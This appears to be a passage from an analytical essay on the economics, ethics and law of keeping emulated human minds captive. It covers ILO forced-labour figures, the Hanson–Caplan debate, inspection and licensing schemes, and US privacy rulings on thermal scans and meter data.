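The ILO estimates that private forced labour of human beings earns $236 billion a year in illegal profits (UN, *ILO / Forced Labour Report*, 2024), or about $10,000 per victim. CTV News reports that the figure is for 2021 and is 37% higher than the ILO's estimate a decade earlier, because employers and traffickers exploited more people and made more from each.

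Profits per victim vary widely around the average. Forced commercial sexual exploitation accounts for 27% of the victims but 73% of the profits, or $173 billion. Dividing profits by the global estimates of victims gives roughly $27,000 a year for each person in sexual exploitation and $3,600 for each person in other private forced labour. An ILO researcher described these profits as wages stolen from workers, so the $3,600 is roughly the human equivalent of the left side of the formula.

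That profit can be worth the risk of prison because the risk is very small. Profits outside the sex industry come to about $63 billion a year, or $50 million for each of the 1,260 or so labour-trafficking convictions in 2023. If conviction were the only deterrent, it would have to cost each convicted offender $50 million on average to make the crime unprofitable. The true figure is lower, because offenders also risk losing their workers in a raid and some pay bribes, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for an ordinary prison sentence to match it.

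### Could wages stay above running costs?

With present chips, nobody would enslave an emulation for ordinary work. At 20,000 H100s per emulation and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone would cost about $17.5 million a year. Owners would start to profit when running an emulation cost less than hiring a human for the same job. If the job paid $50,000 a year and an emulation cost $10,000 a year to run, the owner would gain $40,000 a year. With a penalty of $100,000, the yearly chance of punishment would have to exceed 40% to deter the owner.

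Unrestricted copying should close this gap. Firms would rent more computers and hire more copies, pushing wages down and the price of hardware up until the two nearly met. In Domar's model, land becomes the valuable possession when workers are plentiful, and here it would be hardware. But somebody has to be willing to be copied at that wage. In the first years after the invention, there might be few scans, and legislators might restrict copying while they decided what to do. The incentive to cheat would then be strongest in those years, when the police had the least experience.

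A low average wage also wouldn't protect unusually talented people. If the best chip designer alive refuses to make copies for less than 500 a year, and a copy costs 100 a year to run, a firm gains 400 a year per copy by stealing her file. The gain is much smaller if the second-best designer is nearly as good and will work for 101. Thieves would probably target the minds whose lawful wages were furthest above their running costs.

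Taxes have the same effect as a minimum wage. A 20% payroll tax on a wage of 101 raises what a lawful employer pays to about 121, and the chance of punishment needed to deter an owner from 0.1% to about 2%. A government could instead help poor emulations by paying them a grant out of general taxation, which would not make lawful workers more expensive to hire. But if every new copy could claim the grant, free copying would soon make it unaffordable.

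The drawback of letting wages fall is that it reduces slavery by making free emulations nearly as poor as slaves. The free emulations could still refuse an order or change employer, and nobody could lawfully torture them, but each would have only 1 a year left after paying to stay alive. Someone who cares about emulations might reasonably prefer a wage of 200 with much better enforcement. Hanson's argument shows that the minimum wage would have victims as well as beneficiaries, and that legislators shouldn't raise wages without also raising the penalty or the chance of punishment.

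### Would captives work well?

The formula also assumes that a captive does as much work as a free emulation. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, thinks that captives would work very well. In 2016 he predicted that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He expects most people not to see emulations as human, and the law to follow public opinion. He also expects humans to choose docile brains to copy. Caplan does not find this terrible, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

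His most original argument is that an owner could find out how much an emulation is able to do. A slave owner who doesn't know what his slaves can do will punish many of them for missing impossible targets. If he threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile, he has to kill 90% of his workforce. The owner of an emulation could run a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, and see how much they achieved. He could then demand the same from every other copy under threat of pain.

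Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He compared emulations to the few hundred most productive people alive today and doubted that torture would make them more productive. Caplan objected in turn that research on motivation deals with workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan argued that they built a bomb quickly because they feared for their lives. But those scientists also enjoyed privileges and prestige, and spies had given them the American design, so we can't tell from this example how much terror achieves by itself.

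Hanson then read up on the economics of slavery and summarised it on Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes four arrangements:

- **Full control.** The owner uses pain to force particular actions, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields.
- **Mixed control.** The slave decides how to do the job and keeps some of the income. This was more common in domestic service and in complex work, where an unhappy slave could do a lot of damage.
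- **Debt.** The slave owes the owner money but otherwise chooses a job and a home.
- **Ransom.** The owner sells the slave's freedom to the slave or to the slave's friends and relatives.

Most jobs today are complex, and Hanson expects emulations' jobs to be more so. Full control of workers would therefore suit few of these jobs. He thinks ordinary debt contracts would work about as well as the milder forms of slavery. He concedes that monitoring workers and preventing their escape are getting easier, and would get easier still among emulations. These are the only modern trends he could think of that favour slavery.

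The best evidence on his side comes from Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* reports that abolition greatly increased farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. Provinces that relied mainly on serfs had lagged behind the others, and after abolition they partly caught up. A likely reason is the end of what economists call the ratchet effect, in which serfs learn to hold back because their lord raises their obligations after a good year.

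Caplan's test copies might get round the ratchet effect, as intended, because an owner can erase the memory of each test, so the worker never learns what its effort led to. But an intelligent emulation could guess that it was in a test, and copies of one mind may well reason alike. If they all held back, the owner would not learn what they could do unless he had a free copy to compare them with.

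Supervision is another difficulty. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if a human owner checked an ordinary emulated worker once a day, three or four years would pass for the worker between checks, about as long as a ship's crew spent away on one of the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but they would need supervision too and might sympathise with the workers.

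An owner could avoid much of this by running captives slowly or giving them short tasks with results that are easy to check. Caplan's case is strongest here, but ordinary AI is also best at short, easily checked tasks. If an AI system can do a job for less than the running cost of an emulation, the owner loses money by using a captive. Long, open-ended jobs are more likely to need a human mind, and Hanson's evidence on motivation matters more for those.

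How much the loss of motivation matters again depends on wages. By Domar's reasoning, a profit-seeking owner gives up slaves only when he loses more in output than he saves on wages. If a free emulation's work is worth its wage, and a captive does 80% as much and costs 100 to run, then at a wage of 200 the captive produces 160 and the owner gains 60. At a wage of 101, it produces about 81 and the owner loses about 19. So even if Hanson is right that captives work badly, a high wage would still make some of them profitable.

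### Docile minds and indifferent juries

The two economists also disagree about docility. In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. Hanson answers in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be that valuable only if slaves often rebelled at great cost, and that today's most productive workers are not especially docile. He thinks slaves, whether rebellious or docile, would be at a disadvantage against free workers.

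A reader of Caplan's post suggested copying people who enjoy serving others. If nobody threatened such an emulation and it worked willingly, its work would not be forced labour under the 1930 definition. Owning it would still be a crime under a freedom law, but the emulation would never complain, and a jury might doubt that there was a victim.

Caplan expects people to treat emulations more like video-game characters than like mammals. If he is right, legislators may never pass a freedom law. Even if they do, police who regard an emulation as a program may not search for it, and judges may treat its captivity as a technical offence. Both p and F would then be small, as they have been for slaveholders in Mauritania.

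Hanson responds in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect their emulations to live decently or die against their will. This is a good reason to think that early volunteers would insist on some protection. It gives less reason to expect protection for people scanned later or without their consent, and an agreement with one laboratory does not bind a thief who copies the file.

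### Owners who want a victim

Some people would keep captives for the sake of cruelty or power. For them, v should replace w in the formula, where v is the amount they would pay for a year of having somebody at their mercy. Lower wages don't reduce v. If v is 10,000, the running cost is 100 and the penalty is 1,000, such an owner would go ahead even if punishment were certain. Cheaper computing lets more people afford a victim.

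Slave owners seem to have had this motive in the past. Domar mentions that Russia had many slaves long before peasants became serfs, when landowners could live on rents from free peasants. Most of these slaves were household servants and retainers. Their owners may have wanted status or personal service, and a low market wage does not make either less attractive.

Sexual abuse in the American South is harder to measure. Hanson wrote that people overrate sex as a motive for slavery there, since white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that nobody knows the share. In interviews by Black interviewers, about 10% of former slaves said their father was white. Hansen added that most slaves lived on plantations with at least 15 slaves, so even 1–2% of births could mean that a large proportion of owners had fathered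 an enslaved child. Birth figures also leave out abuse that did not result in a child.

Owners could also profit from cruelty by selling access to captive emulations. The high profits of forced sexual exploitation similarly come from customers, many of whom want something that few people would agree to at an ordinary wage. Free emulations might work as accountants for 101 a year and still refuse to be tortured for any sum, so competition from them would not bring down the price of access to captive ones.

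An owner could abuse emulations without being a sadist. Many players have tormented characters in the video game *The Sims*, but this is little evidence of how they treat people, because they know the characters feel nothing. Somebody who believed the same of emulations might torment one out of curiosity or boredom. Hanson also suggests that people might have a passion for dominating creatures they don't respect, and might indulge it even if it made their workers less productive.

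In response to fears of mass torture, Hanson argues that most emulated experience won't be torture, because torture usually earns nothing and even rich sadists could afford only a small share of that experience. He adds that anyone troubled by the absolute amount of torture should object to any growing civilisation, because growth brings more of everything, including torture.

He is probably right about the share, unless Caplan is right that terror is a productive way to manage emulations. But a small share can still be a great many victims. Suppose that 80,000 people, or about one in 100,000, each spent $1,000 a year on captives. If each emulation cost $1,000 a year to run, there would be 80,000 victims, but if each cost $1, there would be 80 million, more than three times the number of people now in private forced labour. Those 80 million would be only 0.008% of a trillion emulations.

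Caring about the absolute number also doesn't commit anyone to ending civilisation. A person can think that a growing population does far more good than harm and still want to prevent the harm where the burden is reasonable. Governments prosecute torture although it makes up a tiny part of human experience, and nobody thinks each case matters less as the population grows. Hanson's answer bears on whether a world with emulations would be good on the whole, but it is not a reason for legislators to neglect the victims.

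The share also offers limited comfort to someone deciding whether to be scanned. If thieves have a one in a million chance of stealing a given emulation each year, the risk over 1,000 years is only 0.1%. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would enjoy a million years of life in that time. Many people would accept those odds, but a stolen copy would remember accepting them and would not get to live the life that made the risk worthwhile.

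## What would it take to police private servers, and who would bear the cost?

Low wages would not deter an owner who wants a victim, so enforcing a freedom law would still require someone to find captives or make emulations harder to capture. Proposals range from a voluntary club to a single system that watches every computer. The proposals that would catch the most owners would also intrude the most on innocent people.

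### An association with surprise inspections

The simplest proposal begins without a government. People who oppose the torture of emulations form an association, open to anyone who accepts its rules, and agree to random surprise inspections of their computers. The association expels anyone it catches mistreating an emulation. Members deal only with one another, so an expelled member loses every customer, supplier and friend in the association.

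Inspections could catch members who abuse emulations on computers that the association knows about. But most people who want to abuse emulations would presumably not join, and expulsion is a weak penalty unless most of the people worth dealing with are members. The proposal therefore also has members use force to stop outsiders from obtaining the technology to make emulations, a power that would in effect make the association a government.

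Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as mistreatment. Some emulations might enjoy frightening or exhausting simulations, much as some people enjoy climbing mountains. An inspector who found an emulation in distress would need to know whether it had agreed to the simulation and could still stop.

The number of inspections needed depends on how much owners gain by cheating. For example, if emulations earn twice their running cost, the yearly chance of punishment may have to exceed 10%. Suppose a country has 10 million computers that could run an emulation, and inspectors find the captive on half their visits to guilty owners. To reach a 10% chance, they would have to visit a fifth of the computers, or 2 million, every year. At $500 a visit, this would cost $1 billion a year.

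If one computer in 10,000 held a captive, those visits would expose about 100 guilty owners a year, at a cost of $10 million each. Almost all of the 2 million visits would be to innocent people. The programme might still be worthwhile if it deterred many other people from holding captives, but taxpayers and honest owners would bear nearly all the cost.

### One overseer for every computer

If a fifth of computers were inspected each year, a captive mind would wait five years on average for a visit, and would experience a far longer wait if it ran faster than a human. A permanent overseer would remove the wait. In one version, a single system has access to all the world's computers and leaves lawful activity alone. It could find a captive even if the owner had no customers, accomplices or friends who might talk.

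In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers, though they don't go as far as proposing a single overseer. They suggest something like child protective services. Their inspector would be a digital mind that discards its memories after reporting, much like Hanson's temporary police copy. Its source code could be public so that owners could check how it worked. But they expect wider use of cryptography to make some things easier to hide.

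Digital inspectors could be very cheap to run. If an emulated inspector used one kilowatt and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2 million one-hour inspections would use about $200,000 of electricity. Someone would still have to visit the building to check that the owner had no hidden second computer.

Whoever gained control of a single overseer might also be able to copy or delete every emulation in the world, so a system meant to free captives could put all emulations under one owner's control. Governments would have other uses for it too. Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wages, gambling laws and drug prohibitions among the rules that might be applied inside computers once most people and businesses were there.

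Bostrom and Shulman point out that an AI could create conscious beings within its own mind and mistreat them, which they call "mind crime". Preventing this abuse might require monitoring an AI's private thought and restricting harms that occur entirely within it. A digital actor would be allowed to play a character in pain, for example, but not by building an internal model of the character that really suffered.

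An emulation of an ordinary human brain presumably couldn't do this, any more than a novelist can, but a much larger mind might. To enforce the rule, an inspector would have to read the thoughts of a free person who was perhaps not suspected of anything. Bostrom and Shulman accept that freedom of thought would need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities. A legislature could exempt minds of human size, but it would then have to decide how much extra computing a person could add to their mind before losing the exemption.

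### Licences to scan and to run emulations

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Chomanski (2022) uses a thought experiment to discuss regulation. A genie offers to turn Balthasar's frozen embryo into a child with good prospects, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's moods and intelligence, or kill the child, at any time. Balthasar could accept if everyone always acted justly, and should refuse if everyone enjoyed cruelty. Most real people are mainly self-interested, so the answer depends on whether institutions give Balthasar good reasons not to abuse his power. Chomanski thinks people who create emulations would be in Balthasar's position.

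He considers licensing creators, monitoring how they treat their emulations, and punishing those who abuse them. He prefers some regulation to a complete ban, partly because a ban could encourage a black market.

Laboratories would need a licence to scan people. Scanning currently requires electron microscopes and skilled staff, so a government could probably find most of the laboratories that do it. Each scan file would also need a licence, and a register would list every lawful copy and the computer that ran it. Inspectors could then catch a laboratory that scanned people without consent, or a host with more copies than the register showed, but a thief would not need a laboratory to copy a licensed file.

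Chomanski worries most that the people who run such a scheme will be no better than the people it regulates. If creating emulations brings money or prestige, companies will try to influence who gets a licence. He also cites research that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and he finds little evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. These findings are a reason to expect modest results from monitoring emulations, though they don't show that children would be as safe if nobody investigated abuse.

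A licence could also limit what kinds of digital mind anyone may create. One scheme would allow a mind only if people have good reason to think they understand its feelings. A new mind would qualify if engineers could in principle make it from a normal human brain by replacing no more than a tenth of the brain at a time with parts that do the same job.

The mind at the end of this process probably has experiences much like a human's. If its experiences were very different from those of the brain at the start, two neighbouring versions along the way would have to differ noticeably. Engineers could switch between those two versions, so that a red apple looked red, then green, then red again. The person would keep insisting that nothing had changed, because the parts do the same job in both versions. It is hard to believe that a rational person could miss such a change. Since the final mind's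 experiences are probably like a human's, inspectors could watch for the signs of suffering known from human brains, and hosts would have to keep the mind out of those states.

Neural networks trained on data and AI systems built from hand-written rules would almost certainly fail the test, because neither is likely to work the way a human brain does. Emulations have the best chance of passing, but under the test a developer could not delete an emulation's capacity for pain, because the altered mind would no longer match a normal human's.

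Several changes could make the scheme less strict:

- Regulators could accept matches with unusual human brains, or with people who use drugs or implants.
- They could accept a rougher match, or approve particular alterations, such as one that makes every pain milder.
- They could approve small alterations one after another, using each approved mind as the starting point for the next.
- They could allow limited suffering that benefits the mind that suffers.

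The first three would leave regulators less sure what the new minds felt, while the last would openly accept some suffering. Even the strict version would do more to prevent cruelty than slavery. It would allow someone to own a docile emulation as long as they never hurt it, and an owner who wanted an emulation to hurt would not apply for a licence.

### Emulations that can't be copied or coerced

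Some protection could be built into the emulation itself. According to Chomanski, Sandberg has suggested encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware. Sandberg would also let emulations own the hardware they run on, or protect that hardware by law, since it is in a sense their body.

An emulation would be very hard to steal if it existed only inside a chip designed not to release the file. But it would have no backup, so it would die if the chip failed, and it could not leave a bad host by moving to another computer. Avoiding these problems would require the chip to allow some transfers, and a thief would try to imitate a permitted one.

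A second kind of protection would give the emulation control over its own experience. If it could switch off pain and ignore anything its captor showed it, the captor could do nothing worse than delete it. The captor could still demand work by threatening to delete it. Programmers would have to make the code for these defences very hard to understand, or the captor could find and remove them. That would also make it harder for inspectors to recognise what a program is.

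Neither protection requires anyone to search an innocent person's computer, and the cost would fall on emulations and the people who make them. But both have to be in place before a theft, so a sadist could still look for an older, unprotected scan or have someone scanned against their will.

### Protection agencies and informers

Chomanski favours competing institutions over a single authority. Emulations could pay private agencies to protect them and switch if the service was bad. They could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes. He argues that this relies less on goodwill, because an agency that neglected emulations would lose customers, whereas a central authority with no competitors would lose no income. Agencies would also have a financial reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one they found could become a customer. He suggests they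 might find secret laboratories by tracing the energy those laboratories use.

Private agencies paid by the emulations they protect could work well for emulations that earn money and can contact an agency. A captive can do neither, so an agency would have to find it at its own expense, in the hope of being paid later. If wages were close to running costs, the rescued emulation would have almost nothing left to pay with. The agency would also need access to other people's electricity records or computers, and somebody would have to stop it from abusing that access.

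People could pay for policing in advance, while they are still free. Chomanski suggests that if an emulation counts as the same person as the original, people could sign contracts with agencies before being scanned. Suppose a million emulations each paid an agency $10 a year to search for stolen copies. If thieves took one file a year, the agency could spend $10 million on each search. The emulations at risk would bear the cost, which seems unfair, but they have the most reason to make sure the agency does its job.

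Rewards could encourage people who know about a captive emulation to come forward. For emulations of animals, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could help a captive human emulation, which may be unable to contact a court. It would appeal to a technician or former spouse who knew about the captive but didn't want to get involved without payment.

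An owner could try to pay witnesses to keep quiet. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the first informer gets 20%. With one witness, the owner could offer $300,000, which is more than the $200,000 reward and much less than the damages. With six witnesses, matching the reward for each would cost $1.2 million, more than losing the case. Rewards would therefore work best against businesses with several employees, and would do nothing about an owner whose secret nobody else knew.

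Rewards would also give some people a reason to want abuse to happen, or to invent it. Chomanski thinks that companies selling liability insurance to the makers of emulations might limit this problem. An insurer would want to check how its customers treated emulations before agreeing to cover lawsuits against them, but someone who secretly held emulations captive would be unlikely to buy such a policy.

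### Searching homes for heat

Few people would accept random searches of homes for mistreated children, spouses, elderly relatives or pets, although such searches would probably uncover a great deal of abuse. Critics of server inspections ask why people should accept random searches for mistreated emulations. One answer is that police already enter homes when they have reason to suspect abuse, but knowing that inspectors will come whether or not anyone suspects you is very different.

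Random inspections are somewhat easier to justify for servers than for homes, because a teacher or neighbour may notice an abused child, while people outside might never notice a captive emulation. But a private computer may hold its owner's letters, photographs and medical records. A free emulation may also live there, and it would have to let inspectors into its home and perhaps into its memories.

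Computers give off heat, so police could search for them from the street, which might seem less intrusive. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). A federal agent suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under strong lamps in his Oregon home. Early one morning in January 1992, the agent and a colleague pointed a thermal camera at it from a car and found that part of the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and electricity bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

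The U.S. Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search. The government had argued that the camera recorded only heat leaving the outside of the house and showed nothing intimate. The majority replied that "all details are intimate details" in a home. Under the ruling, police normally need a warrant to learn something about the inside of a home with a device that the general public doesn't commonly use, if they could otherwise have learned it only by entering.

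Police in the United States therefore can't drive through a town scanning houses for warm basements. They would need a warrant to scan a house, and evidence against its owner to get the warrant. The ruling's protection could weaken as thermal cameras become common, and it is strongest for homes. The court had earlier allowed detailed aerial photography of a chemical plant, so looking for cooling equipment on an industrial site would be easier to defend. A scan would reveal little about a small server anyway, since a kilowatt of heat could come from an ordinary heater.

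Electricity meters raise the same problem. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an Illinois city was conducting a search when its meters recorded each home's use every 15 minutes, because the data could reveal when people slept and which appliances they used. The court found the search reasonable because the city's utility collected the data to manage its network and would not give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if police could get the data more easily. A city that collected the data to look for captives could not rely on this ruling.

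Sacramento's utility helped the police look for suspects by searching the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year for signs of cannabis growing, according to EFF, a digital rights group that represented the people who sued. The utility passed more than 33,000 tips to the police, or about one for every 20 customers.

The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) ordered the utility to stop handing over customer data for whole postal areas unless there was an ongoing investigation. The utility had been using a form preprinted with a statement that an investigation was under way. But the court relied on a state privacy statute and rejected the claim under California's constitution. State legislators might therefore be able to allow searches for hidden emulations by changing the statute.

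Records held by technology companies now have more protection too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes a June 2026 decision in a robbery case. Police had made Google identify phones near a credit union around the time it was robbed. The court held, six to three, that obtaining even two hours of a person's location data was a search, but it did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Police who asked a utility for every home with a steady load of one kilowatt would face a similar question, because they too would be searching many people's records to look for a suspect.

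### Inspecting only large computers

A government could avoid most of these problems by inspecting only large or licensed hardware. Companies that run data centres could accept inspections as a condition of their licence, while households kept their privacy. Whether this would protect emulations depends on how many could run on the computers that were not inspected.

The table shows how many emulations could run at human speed on three sizes of computer if one emulation now requires 20,000 H100s, or 20 megawatts, and chip efficiency doubles every two years.

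| Years from now | Power for one emulation | House using 10 kW | Container using 100 kW | Site using 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 MW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 kW | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| 30 | 0.6 kW | 16 | 160 | 16,000 |

At present, a government could exempt every site below 10 MW without leaving room for one captive mind running at human speed. In 20 years it would have to inspect containers, and in 30 years houses. If houses were still exempt then and one home in 10,000 held 16 captives, a country with 30 million homes would have 48,000 captives beyond the reach of inspectors. Slow progress in computer memory could delay this, but an exemption for small computers may already be unsafe by the time anyone needs a freedom law.

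Legislators could instead set the limit by computing power and license any machine capable of running one emulation. No machine below the limit could then run a captive at human speed, but more people would need licences as computers improved, and eventually these could include anyone with a good gaming computer. A register of chips would make licensing easier to administer, but inspectors would still end up visiting people's homes.

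A compromise would be to inspect large sites routinely and homes only with a warrant. This would prevent the largest private slave workforces, since an owner with 16,000 captives would need a licensed site. It would miss most people who keep a few captives for their own amusement, and the public may not accept any way of finding these owners.

### Would governments keep enforcing the law?

Even a well-designed system needs a government that wants to use it. Democratic governments respect people's rights partly because the people could rise up against them. Emulations on private servers couldn't, so even if a government protected them at first, its policy would drift over time towards the interests of those who could influence it. The same argument applies to human beings if governments ever have armies of autonomous drones and no longer need to fear a revolt.

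The treatment of animals supports this pessimism. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He also doubts that voters would care enough to check whether the government was protecting emulations. Mauritania's failure to prosecute known slaveholders shows that a law can remain in force long after officials have lost interest in enforcing it.

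Children are a partial counterexample, because governments protect them even though they can't vote or revolt. But most voters have been parents or care about particular children, and few would feel the same about a copy of a stranger on someone else's computer.

Free emulations might push for the policing of private servers, because they would fear the theft of their own files. If they did much of a country's work and paid much of its tax, politicians would have to listen to them. It is less certain that they could vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if somebody can mass-produce minds that support a cause, a country has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies to discourage such copying. An illegal copy rescued from captivity could therefore have less political power than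 other citizens.

Governments may also have selfish reasons to watch private servers. Much of a country's wealth could consist of skilled minds that a thief could copy, and Bostrom and Shulman expect that some dangerous AIs may need close surveillance. Surveillance systems built for these purposes could also find captive minds. But officials who cared mainly about theft or security might ignore an owner who tortured a copy of somebody unimportant.

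A more hopeful reply is that the first emulations could shape laws, technology and public attitudes while these were still new. They would be few and probably famous, and laboratories would need volunteers, who might refuse to be scanned without tamper-resistant hardware and a right for outsiders to sue. Bostrom and Shulman think advanced AI could make institutions extremely stable, for instance by having exact copies of minds committed to minority rights enforce those rights. Such institutions might resist the drift the pessimists expect, but the same methods could keep a tyranny in power.

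The first emulations would also have to keep their influence as others joined them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of themselves to form an enormous exploited underclass. Emulations that had never asked for protections might then vastly outnumber the volunteers who had bargained for strong ones.
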